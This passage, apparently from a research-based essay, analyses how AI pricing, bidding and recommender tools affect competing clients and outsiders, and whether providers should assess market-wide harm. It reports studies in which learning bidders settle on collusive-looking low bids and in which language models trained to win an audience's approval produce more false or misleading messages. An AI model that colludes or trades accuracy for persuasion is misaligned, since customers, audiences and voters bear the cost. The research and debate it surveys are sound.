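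In markets affected by a merger, the average increase in concentration reduced Google's revenue by an estimated 11.3%. The decline came from lower prices per click, and concentration was not similarly linked to the number of keywords or searches. The estimate covers only the short run. Google could respond by raising minimum prices or offering fewer ad slots, and Decarolis and Rovigatti describe signs that it later did both.

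An agency can also end an advertising race between its clients. Rival firms often bid on searches for one another's brand names, although they might all earn more if each bid only on its own. This is the same trap as in the two-shop table. A shared agency can bid on each brand name only for the client that owns it. Decarolis and Rovigatti consider this lawful if the agency decides alone and its clients have not agreed to use it for that purpose. The clients save money, but a shopper who searches for one brand may no longer see a cheaper rival's ad.

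The effect of a shared provider therefore depends partly on who pays it. An agency works for advertisers and gains by lowering their costs, whereas a platform that supplies autobidders also sells the ad slots. In an article from the American Economic Association, Decarolis warned that platforms could offer bidding tools directly to advertisers, bypassing the agencies and keeping platform profits high.

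### Programs that learn to bid low

Bids can fall even when advertisers don't share an agency. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had two Q-learning programs bid against each other in repeated auctions for a slot worth 1 to each of them. Each program could bid any of 19 amounts from 0.05 to 0.95. It stored only a running estimate of how well each bid paid, and it couldn't see the other's bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran the experiment 1,000 times for each auction format, with a million auctions per run.

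In a single auction under either first-price or second-price rules, the only Nash equilibrium is for both programs to bid 0.95. Under second-price rules the programs reached it, and the seller earned 0.95 per auction. Under first-price rules the seller earned an average of 0.24.

The difference arises after one program outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.30 and one of them tries 0.60. Under second-price rules it wins and pays 0.30, so it has no reason to lower its bid. Under first-price rules it pays 0.60 and soon learns that 0.35 would also have won. Meanwhile, the losing program tries other bids. When their bids are equal again, they tend to be lower under first-price rules than under second-price rules. If both are bidding 0.35, each finds that it earns less than it did at 0.30, and their bids drift back down.

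Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. When they started both programs at bids of 0.40, bids climbed back to the competitive level under second-price rules but stayed low under first-price rules. When they changed the programs to try low bids more often, bids tended to stay below the competitive level in both formats. These results support the idea that a downward pull on winning bids causes the difference.

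Telling the programs the lowest bid that would have won removed most of the effect, and bids rose to about 0.90. A program that bids 0.35 can then calculate that 0.30 would have lost, so it stops rating 0.30 as a good bid. Google began giving buyers this information in 2019, when it moved its display ad auctions from second-price to first-price rules. But more sophisticated programs might use the same information to coordinate, as the pricing programs did when they had access to one another's prices.

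Low bids in this experiment hurt the website that sells the space. The two programs value the slot equally, so the total value is the same whichever one wins, and the 0.71 per auction that the website loses goes to the advertisers. The website may still have less money to spend on what attracts its readers.

The result does not extend to all bidding software. When Rawat varied many settings at once, the auction format made almost no difference to Q-learning programs with fixed values, and the number of bidders mattered far more. Second-price auctions earned more than first-price auctions from programs that also used information about each slot, but first-price auctions earned more from programs that spread a fixed budget over many auctions. These budgeted programs are closer to the software that large ad platforms use. They also bid below value when their budgets are tight, so a regulator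 cannot infer collusion from low bids alone.

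## Recommenders and content tuned for engagement

Businesses can compete for attention in a ranking without buying it at auction. A *recommender* is the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees first, and two groups of clients might ask an AI system to increase engagement with these items. Platforms such as TikTok and Instagram compete for people's time, so they want a recommender that keeps people watching. Creators, sellers and political campaigns want content that will reach the top of a platform's ranking. The audience and people who don't use the platform are outsiders.

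### From predicted clicks to exposure

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred of them, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The recommender removes clearly illegal posts, then picks candidates for each reader and ranks them.

The ranking usually depends on what the reader is likely to do, such as click, share or like, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. A simple version of the calculation is

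score = Σₖ *wₖ* × (probability of reaction *k*)

where *wₖ* is the weight the platform gives to that reaction. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27. If a reader has a 10% chance of liking a recipe and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, the recipe scores 0.127. An insult to the reader's football team, with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.29 and appears higher up.

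Creators can adapt to a recommender's formula without knowing it, because they can see which of their posts reached many people. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were much more likely to share posts about political opponents. Rival campaigns that notice this each have a reason to write more of those posts.

### A contest for attention worth 100

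Suppose an audience's attention is worth 100 in sales, and *n* rivals spend money on content to win it. Each rival's share of the attention equals its share of the total spending. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock compared a contest like this to a lottery in which the players buy tickets.

If rival *i* spends *xᵢ* and total spending is *X*, the rival earns 100*xᵢ*/*X* − *xᵢ*. Spending 1 more brings in about 100(*X* − *xᵢ*)/*X*², so the rival gains by spending more until that figure falls to 1. When all *n* rivals are alike, *X* = *nxᵢ*, and each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*² in equilibrium.

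| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When ten rivals compete, each wins attention worth 10 and spends 9 to get it, keeping 1. If they all spent a tenth as much, their shares would be the same and each would keep 9.1.

Suppose there are two rivals, and a provider offers an AI tool that halves the cost of producing content. If one rival buys it, that rival's share of the audience rises from one half to two thirds and its profit rises from 25 to about 44, while the other's profit falls to about 11. If the second rival buys the tool too, both profits return to 25, before subtracting the tool's price. Each rival still spends 25 on content, but the audience now has twice as much to scroll through.

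The provider could charge each rival nearly 14 for this tool. Both would pay, since a rival without it would earn only 11, and each would end up with little more than 11, down from 25.

Whether the spending is wasted depends on what it buys. Let *v* be the value to the audience of each 1 that the rivals spend. Two rivals spend 50 between them, so everyone together gets 100 − 50 + 50*v*. If the money goes on testing forty versions of a thumbnail, *v* is close to zero and nearly all of it is wasted. If it pays for a reporter to check the facts, *v* may well be above 1, and the contest does more good than harm. *v* could also be negative, for example if the money keeps people watching something they later regret. The rivals keep 50 between them in every case, so their accounts would not show the difference.

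The calculation also assumes that total attention is fixed, but better videos might attract people who would otherwise have been bored or asleep.

### Quality and clickbait in the same post

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much quality and how much clickbait to put into a post. Both raise engagement. Clickbait, such as a sensational headline, costs the creator less than quality but makes the post less pleasant to read.

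In a simple case of their model, a post's engagement is its quality plus its tricks. A viewer gains 1 + quality − tricks from watching it, and does something else if that is negative. Two creators compete for the viewer, and the one the platform recommends gains 1. Each unit of quality lowers a creator's payoff by 1, but tricks don't lower it.

If the platform ranks by engagement, each creator adds clickbait until the viewer is only just willing to stay. Viewers tolerate more clickbait in better posts, so the best posts have the most. Creators vary their quality unpredictably between 0 and 1 because a rival could narrowly beat a predictable choice. The equations give these averages for three ways of ranking.

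| Platform ranks by | Quality of the post shown | Viewer's gain | Engagement | Creators' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement encourages quality, but it also encourages tricks that cancel the viewer's whole gain from that quality. Only the platform prefers this ranking. Both the viewer and the creators would be better off with a random choice between two plain posts, since under engagement ranking the creators use up the whole value of the viewer's attention in competing for it.

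Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random recommendations whenever users are all alike and a plain post would be worth something to them. When users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, either method can be better for them. The platform can also lose in that case, because creators target narrow groups and invest less in quality. Ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. However, quality is harder to measure than clicks.

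The model also implies that making tricks harder can lower the quality people see, because creators then put more of their effort into the tricks. Publishing the ranking formula might therefore help, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game it.

Weak evidence suggests that quality and tricks go together. Immorlica and colleagues used survey data in which Twitter users had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological feed. But this treats likes as a sign of quality, and people may have liked some of those tweets for their anger.

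### Models trained to win an audience

Language models let a seller or campaign test its content on a simulated audience before any person sees it. In El and Zou's "Moloch's Bargain" experiment, the audience was twenty fictional people, each with a short biography and all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each read two competing messages, commented on both and chose one.

Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates and social media posts about real news stories. One training method taught a model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. Another, *text feedback*, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

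The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain | False messages before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
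| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |

The largest gain came with the largest rise in false posts. One trained model's post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, based on a news story that gave it as at least 78. In the sales task, a trained model's pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product listing did not mention the material. But Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

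El and Zou's abstract gives less reliable comparisons for sales and elections. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. The election figures, a 4.9% gain and a 22.3% rise in disinformation, come from different models.

The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, income and similar details. The trained models again won more often, and misleading sales pitches rose by an average of 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and three of the four trained models produced less social media disinformation than before.

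Real people shared at least some of the simulated customers' preferences. In 925 comparisons, they preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56% of the time, about what the simulation had predicted. El and Zou did not test the election or social media tasks on real people, and they point out that real users might recognise an invented fact and hold it against the author.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides larger-scale evidence from real people, with experiments on 19 language models and 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. More elaborate lies may not help, though. When language models made competing bids in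 *Evolving Deception* (2026), reasoning models told denser lies but did not win more often.

El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version, like a pilot in which only one of two rival sellers has the new tool. If both sellers used the trained Llama model, each would again win half the time on average, so the 5.9-point gain would disappear, but customers would still see the additional false claims. When El and Zou matched their two training methods against each other, the average difference was less than 2 points in every task.

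### Do users choose what they like?

A platform could reply that nobody forces people to click, and that if they spend longer on a feed ranked by engagement, they presumably like it better. Twitter's internal tests did find that people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-based feed than with one that showed the newest tweets first.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to compare two kinds of feed. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. The participants then rated the tweets in random order.

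The engagement-based tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary from their average.) They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. After reading them, readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first feed, by 0.18. These results give the platform's reply some support for tweets in general, but not for political tweets, where people engaged with material they said they did not want.

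Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in autumn 2024. Their 715 participants generally followed accounts whose posts matched their stated values (average correlation 0.30). But the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express values the participants ranked lower (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

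Replies may explain part of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. A recommender that gives replies a high weight will show readers more posts like the ones they argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether this causes the mismatch.

Neither study shows that the feed changes people for long. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between political groups. But those experiments changed only some users' feeds, so creators had little reason to write differently. Milli and colleagues could not measure how creators respond to the algorithm either. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets to suit it, those tweets would appear in the newest-first feed too, and the comparison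 would understate the algorithm's effect.

Survey answers also cost nothing, and people may claim better taste than they have. Real money is a stricter test.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured the dollar value that more than 1,000 American college students placed on TikTok and Instagram. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. Students had a reason to answer honestly because they might receive a random cash offer, and their answer would determine whether they accepted it.

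The researchers then asked students about leaving when the other participants at their university had also received offers to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate their accounts.

| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
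| Payment needed when others have offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

TikTok is worth $55 to its average user when the alternative is being left out while others use it, but minus $24 when the alternative is a campus where nobody uses it. The usual way of valuing a product would count only the $55 in the first row. In the study's framework, the $79 difference is the cost of being left out. For Instagram, that cost is $53.

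Bursztyn and colleagues define a *product market trap* as a case where people choose to use a product even though they would be better off if nobody did. They found that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were in one. These users are in a similar position to the two shops that both spend heavily on advertising, except that they are the audience rather than the clients. The platforms also harmed people who did not use them. According to the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), 83% of people who did not use TikTok would pay to have it switched off for everyone.

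The students might simply have disliked technology companies, or wanted their friends to look at their phones less. To test this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which the students wanted to keep.

The final question was partly hypothetical, because the researchers would switch off accounts together only if two thirds of a university's students took part. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of that at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. The TikTok results are also inconsistent, since 60% of users would pay to have it switched off on campus but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. College students may differ from other users.

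The experiment measures the effect of having the platforms and does not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Students might also fear missing out if feeds showed the newest posts first. But a company that wants people to spend more time on its platform has a reason to make staying away unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues give an example from outside social media, the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone. The bubbles may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't have one, without making the phone any better.

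### Do bad feeds drive users away?

In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, creators stop adding tricks only when viewers would gain nothing by staying. Competition in the model therefore limits how bad a feed can become, because people can leave, but viewers still end up worse off than with random recommendations.

*Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models a platform whose quality depends on who uses it. When users who care about quality leave, the content gets worse, which can drive away more people even from a very large platform. A platform that understood this would have a reason to limit advertising, and perhaps tuning for engagement, to keep its best contributors.

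A rival's bad behaviour can even benefit users. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a competitor of Instagram that switches to extremely addictive content. The competitor's users stay longer each time but come back less often. Instagram might respond by showing fewer ads to compete for people's time.

These models treat leaving as a choice each user makes alone, and the student experiment suggests that the threat of leaving can be weak. If everyone else stays on Instagram, a student who would need $47 to give it up for four weeks will tolerate a worse feed until it has lost $47 of its value to them, even though they might already prefer that everyone left.

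## Should providers evaluate effects across the market?

A pricing tool can raise the profit of every client that uses it and still cost customers more than the clients gain. The argument that its provider should look for such harm runs as follows:

1. Some objectives do foreseeable harm when many competing clients pursue them.
2. No single client can see the whole harm or prevent it.
3. The provider can see more of it than any client can.
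4. The provider's choices change how much harm there is.
5. Checking costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.
6. Therefore, a provider that sells to competing clients should evaluate an objective's market-wide effect.

For pricing software, the UK competition authority's warning in 2018 and the higher margins at German petrol stations make the harm foreseeable.

A station owner knows her own margin but may not know what software the station opposite uses. Even if she understood the harm, she could do little about it alone. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, describes Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, in which a manufacturer that improved its workers' conditions would lose business to a harsher rival.

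The provider at least has a list of its clients. Assad and colleagues had to infer which gas stations used pricing software, but the companies that sold the software could have looked this up.

Checking need not be expensive either. Lee's comparison of four language models took 176,000 pricing decisions in total, and a tool that reprices a thousand products every hour makes about that many in a week. A realistic simulation would cost more, mostly in staff time, but a provider with only one client in each town has much less to check.

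This argument supports a duty to investigate effects across the market, not a duty to refuse to sell the tool. A provider that finds harm could change the tool's default settings, warn its clients, tell a regulator, or keep selling if it decides that the benefits are larger. To establish that the provider should refuse, a critic would also have to show that refusing prevents enough harm to justify what clients and their customers lose, and that no milder step would work as well.

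### Can one contributor make a difference?

Premise 4, that the provider's choices change how much harm occurs, is the most open to doubt. Anyone who contributes to a large harm can say that it would have happened anyway, and philosophers have long argued about when this is a good excuse.

Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2021) discuss a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover. In his best-known example, a hundred villagers each have a lunch of 100 beans, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches disappear. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. Similarly, the pilot client in the market of a hundred took only 0.05 from each of its 99 rivals, but 4.95 in total.

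Other harms increase in steps, each time enough more people contribute. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises, but one in 25 causes it to raise 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should therefore expect to cause one more chicken to be raised, on average. If raising that chicken does more harm than eating it does good, the purchase's expected harm outweighs its expected benefit, even though it will probably make no difference.

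Kagan rejects giving each contributor an equal share of the credit for the total. Suppose five people save 25 lives in an operation that needed only four of them. Equal shares would credit each with five lives, so the fifth person could claim to do more good by staying than by leaving to save one other life, even though his help adds nothing. By the same reasoning, a provider with 30% of a market does not necessarily cause 30% of the harm there.

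The argument from the butcher's crates works only if a single act has some chance of crossing a threshold. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Julia Nefsky (2023) doubts that this is always so, using an example from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the water will be shared among ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One more pint gives each man about one more drop, which seems too little for him to feel.

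Kagan and others reply that if no single drop mattered, ten thousand drops could not matter either. According to Venkatesh, Nefsky answers that this argument is the paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap. She thinks philosophers still have to solve that paradox and cannot use it to refute her.

*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, describes Mark Budolfson's more practical objection that a shopper may know about buffers in the supply chain. For example, if a shop throws away unsold chickens every evening, a customer might be nearly certain that buying one more won't affect the next order. The expected harm of that purchase could then be far less than one chicken's worth.

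Nefsky thinks an act can help to bring about a result without making the difference by itself, so she does not conclude that people may do as they like. But she says the main reason for acting must concern the result. Christopher Kutz instead holds people accountable for what they do together if each intends to do their part. Nefsky replies that if pouring in a pint of water matters only because it expresses concern for the thirsty men, holding up a supportive banner would do just as well. Likewise, if a provider's refusal changes nothing in the market and only expresses disapproval, the provider could express it just as well in a press release.

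### A provider decides for many clients at once

These puzzles arise because each person controls so little. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses another of Parfit's examples, in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim cannot feel any single notch, but the thousand together cause excruciating pain. A provider that serves 30% of a market is like one torturer who turns the dial 300 notches, which the victim can feel.

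The uncertainty about thresholds shrinks in the same way. Someone who decides for 25 of the butcher's customers at once will change his orders by exactly one crate. If a town has two petrol stations and margins rise only when both use the software, a provider that supplies both causes the rise.

In the market of a hundred clients, where average earnings are 10 − 3*s* at an adoption share of *s*, one client's adoption lowers the clients' combined earnings by 3. A provider that signs up thirty clients lowers them by 90. Because it makes this choice through a single policy, such as a default setting or a sales rule, it cannot argue that its contribution is too small to matter, though it can still argue that another provider would have made the same sale.

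### "If we don't sell it, someone else will"

Venkatesh calls this situation *pre-emption* and illustrates it with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, thinks nobody should develop chemical weapons, but he knows that if he turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, another chemist will take it. His work could have a very large effect, but refusing the job would change nothing because the same research would go ahead. Kagan's appeal to small chances does not help here, since George's taking the job does not make the research any more likely to happen.

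When one party stops doing something harmful, others often replace only part of the harm. Venkatesh thinks that cutting one's carbon emissions by a tonne probably cuts the world's total by less than a tonne, because other people will burn some of the fuel. Suppose 30% of the competing clients in a market pursue a harmful objective, all through one provider. If the provider refuses to support the objective and 80% of those clients go elsewhere for it, adoption falls by only 6 percentage points, to 24%. In general, if a share *m* of the market's clients pursue the objective through a provider, and a fraction *r* of them find a substitute when refused, refusal reduces adoption by *m*(1 − *r*).

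| Provider's decision | Adoption share | Average client earns |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0.30 | 9.10 |
| Refuse, and 80% of clients go elsewhere | 0.24 | 9.28 |
| Refuse, and no client finds a substitute | 0 | 10.00 |

Refusal therefore has a fifth of its apparent benefit. It could also make matters worse if the substitute is more harmful. Lee's results suggest, for example, that customers would be worse off if DeepSeek's provider refused two of four sellers and those sellers switched to Gemini.

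Refusal can be more effective than the 6 points suggest when the harm occurs only above a threshold of adoption. Suppose the provider supplies both petrol stations in many two-station towns, where margins rise only if both stations adopt, and then stops. If each station has an independent 80% chance of finding a substitute, both will find one in 64% of the towns. Refusal then prevents the higher margins in 36% of the towns, although it reduces adoption by only 20%. The effect is smaller if the two stations tend to make the same choice, for instance because one rival provider approaches them both.

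The fraction that goes elsewhere should be estimated rather than assumed. Kuhn argues in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that people choosing careers exaggerate how replaceable they are. For example, some firms hire every qualified applicant they can find, so turning down a job there does not free a place for someone else. Software is probably easier to replace than an employee, because a rival provider can serve another client at little extra cost. But some clients may not think a new system is worth the trouble of installing. The provider is also a poor judge of the fraction, since a high estimate lets it keep the sale. According to Pomona College, Glover worried that people would use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway to rationalise terrible behaviour.

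Even when each provider's estimate is accurate, a group of providers can produce a bad result. Suppose five providers each serve a fifth of a market in which every client has adopted the objective. Each correctly estimates that if it alone refused to supply the objective, 80% of its clients would go to the other four, so adoption would fall by only 4 percentage points. If all five refused, only clients that built their own tools would still use it. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) calls this structure an "each/we dilemma", because each party acts rightly by its own standard but together they produce a bad result. The blog post takes a more forgiving view of a provider whose rivals will sell regardless, on the grounds that refusing would be pointless and the fault would lie with the rivals.

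### Evaluating, publishing and refusing

The replacement objection is much weaker against evaluating, because a provider can respond to the results in ways other than refusal. Bichler and colleagues found that changing how a seller deployed a language model could lower prices from near the monopoly level almost to cost. If a provider made a low-price set-up its default and only 10% of its clients left, the change would cover 27 of the 30 points instead of 6.

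How many clients leave will depend on how much the change costs each of them. In the market of a hundred, a client that gave up the harmful objective would earn 2 less than rivals that kept it, so many would probably leave. Changing the default works best when an objective gives each client a small advantage but does a lot of harm in total.

These numbers also limit what an evaluation should cost. Suppose customers would lose $10 million a year if the whole market adopted an objective, and the loss is proportional to the adoption share. The provider thinks there is a 10% chance that its objective is harmful in this way and that a test would reveal it. If the provider could respond only by refusing, the test would save customers an expected $60,000 a year. If it could change the default and keep 90% of its clients, the expected saving would be $270,000 a year. Testing would not help customers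 if the provider would keep selling the objective unchanged whatever it found, unless it told someone else the result.

Publishing the results can affect the other 70% of the market too. Rival providers could test their own products in the same way, and a regulator could ask why a harmful default is still on sale. But sellers who read that a certain set-up keeps prices near the monopoly level may want to use it. A provider might therefore publish the effect on customers and send the exact settings only to the regulator.

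Refusal makes most sense when no design change would help and few clients could find a substitute. It might also encourage other providers to refuse. Glover noted that an act with a negligible direct effect can start a spiral, as when a political party loses support because it has already lost support. But refusal may not spread this way, because a provider that refuses also loses customers to its rivals.

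### Does a provider know enough?

A provider cannot see its clients' costs, the other providers' clients or the customers who gave up and bought nothing. Its simulations may also be wrong. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices depended heavily on the number of sellers, so a provider that simulated the wrong number could badly misjudge the harm.

Harrington expects an outside developer to have more expertise, more data and stronger reasons to invest in a pricing algorithm than the firms that license it. In his model, the clients treat the algorithm as a black box, while the developer designs it knowing that the algorithm may compete against itself. A developer that can consider this when setting its fee can also consider it when testing for harm.

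This reply is weaker for a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model. Another business may build the pricing tool and sell it under its own name, and the model's maker may never learn which shops use it. That business can better evaluate the tool in particular markets. The model's maker can still test copies of its model against one another and test any pricing blueprint it publishes.

When a provider doesn't know whether its tool raises prices, it also has a much better reason to test the tool than to withdraw it.

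### Who gave providers the authority?

AI providers have no public mandate to decide how much petrol should cost. If a provider withheld a tool because it disliked the effect on prices, it would be making a decision that people normally leave to legislatures, courts and competition authorities. It might also decide in its own favour. For instance, a platform that sells ad slots could conclude that the advertising race is harmless.

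This is a strong objection to a provider that wants to steer a whole market, but a provider can evaluate its product without governing anyone. It already influences the market by choosing default settings, and remaining ignorant of the effects gives it no greater mandate to do so. Publishing its findings would help public authorities make the decisions that belong to them.

An evaluation can still contain political judgements, such as how many dollars of profit make up for a dollar that customers lose. The provider can avoid making that judgement by reporting each group's outcome separately. In the four-seller market, for example, it would list both the sellers' gain from monopoly prices and the customers' larger loss. A reader who cares only about total value and one who cares mainly about customers could both use those figures. A provider could still design a flattering test or withhold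 a bad result, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check its work.

### Loyalty to clients who are rivals

A shop that pays for a bidding tool expects it to serve the shop. The shop might fairly object if the provider weakened the tool to protect its competitors.

Parfit's dilemma of two parents shows what can go wrong when everyone is loyal. In the version given in *Solving prisoners dilemma* (2005), each parent can either give their own child a benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a somewhat larger one. Suppose the benefits are 2 and 3. A parent devoted to their own child chooses the 2, whatever the other parent does. If both do this, each child gets 2 when each could have had 3. Parfit thought a moral theory should not defeat its own aims in this way when everyone follows it. *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically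 Directly Collectively* (2024), a working paper by Budolfson, argues, however, that any plausible morality will sometimes do so. If he is right, the bad result for the children does not by itself prove that the parents should have been less loyal.

The provider is in a different position from either parent because it serves both shops. If it helps each to spend heavily, each earns 3 instead of 5. Loyalty to its clients as a group gives it a reason to find this out and tell them. It would still owe each shop confidentiality, so it should not use one shop's sales records to explain the problem to the other.

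Pricing is harder because the clients may all benefit while their customers pay higher prices. Loyalty to the clients gives the provider no reason to look for this harm, so any duty to look must come from what it owes the people its product affects. If it finds harm, loyalty may limit how it responds. For example, it should tell clients when it changes a default instead of secretly making their tools less profitable. But a client that shares a supplier with its rival can hardly expect the supplier never to examine what happens when both use its service.

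### When restraint becomes a cartel

If the provider tells both shops' bidding tools to spend modestly, the advertising race ends and the shops' combined profit rises from 6 to 10. If the provider tells two sellers' pricing tools to stop undercutting each other, it raises the sellers' profits in the same way but is organising a cartel.

Because of this danger, the developer in Harrington's model charges a flat fee. He writes that a developer paid out of rivals' profits "could effectively act as a cartel manager".

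The two cases differ partly in who pays for the clients' gain. Customers pay when sellers stop undercutting each other. When shops stop outbidding each other for ad space, much of the gain comes from the website selling the space, and shoppers may also lose if they no longer see a cheaper rival's ad. A truce between advertisers could therefore harm outsiders even if it is well meant.

Most of the risk comes from what the provider does after it evaluates. It can generally change a default alone if the change makes its clients compete harder on price. If the change would make them compete less, the provider should first show its evidence to a competition authority. The five providers who could end a harmful practice by all refusing to support it should be equally cautious, since an agreement between rivals not to sell something itself restricts competition.

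### Would competition between providers be enough?

Perhaps no provider needs to look for harm, because a user who dislikes one AI model can consult another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their setting, several AI models advise one user, each with its own preferences about what the user does. No individual model needs to share the user's aims. The main condition is that some weighted average of the models' preferences is close to the user's.

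One example is a doctor who consults AI models made by drug companies. Each model's objective rewards the patient's recovery but also favours its maker's drug. Suppose this bias adds 0.3 to the score a model gives its maker's drug and subtracts 0.3 from the other drug's score.

| | Benefit to the patient | Model 1's score | Model 2's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
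| Drug 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The biases cancel, so the average score equals the benefit to the patient. The proof then uses the fact that, in a Nash equilibrium, neither company gains by making its model perfectly helpful to the doctor. If the doctor would act the same way whichever company did this, the average score cannot rise, so the benefit to the patient cannot rise either. The doctor must therefore already be doing as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

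If the average differs from the user's preferences by up to ε, apart from a constant, the user loses at most 2ε. Biases that all the companies share do not cancel in the average. Suppose both models also add 0.3 to any drug compared with exercise. With the best choice of constant, ε is still 0.15, so the doctor could lose up to 0.30 under the guarantee.

The theorem also requires the companies to fix in advance how their models will converse, and the user to know this and respond in the best way. Finally, a perfectly aligned model must be able to lead her to the best action. Collina and colleagues relax this last condition for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the better option. The guarantee is then looser, because it also depends on how much the outcome varies with which model becomes helpful. In a third version, the user tests every model and then relies only on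 the one that serves her best. She again does about as well as with an aligned model, without any extra assumption about what she could learn.

Some evidence suggests that averages of models can be better aligned than single models. Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for a person, and then under 100 rephrased versions of that prompt. The best weighted average of the judgments from the rephrased versions matched the original judgments substantially better than those from any single version. They found the same pattern with real people's answers to opinion polls.

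These guarantees all protect the user. If the user is a shop that wants to win ad auctions, an ideal adviser helps it spend heavily, and a rival shop gets equally good advice. If the user is a landlord who wants the highest profit, competition between providers may produce better software for raising rents. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, competition can improve direct alignment without improving social alignment.

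Competition also strengthens the replacement objection, because a client refused by one provider can more easily find another when there are many. A landlord can test several products and choose the one that serves him best, but his tenants have no say in his choice.

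## How a provider could measure effects across the market

Software companies usually test a new tool by giving it to randomly chosen clients and comparing them with the rest. This *A/B test* works well if the clients do not affect one another. But if they compete, the clients without the tool may do worse because others have it, and the business they lose then looks like a benefit of the tool.

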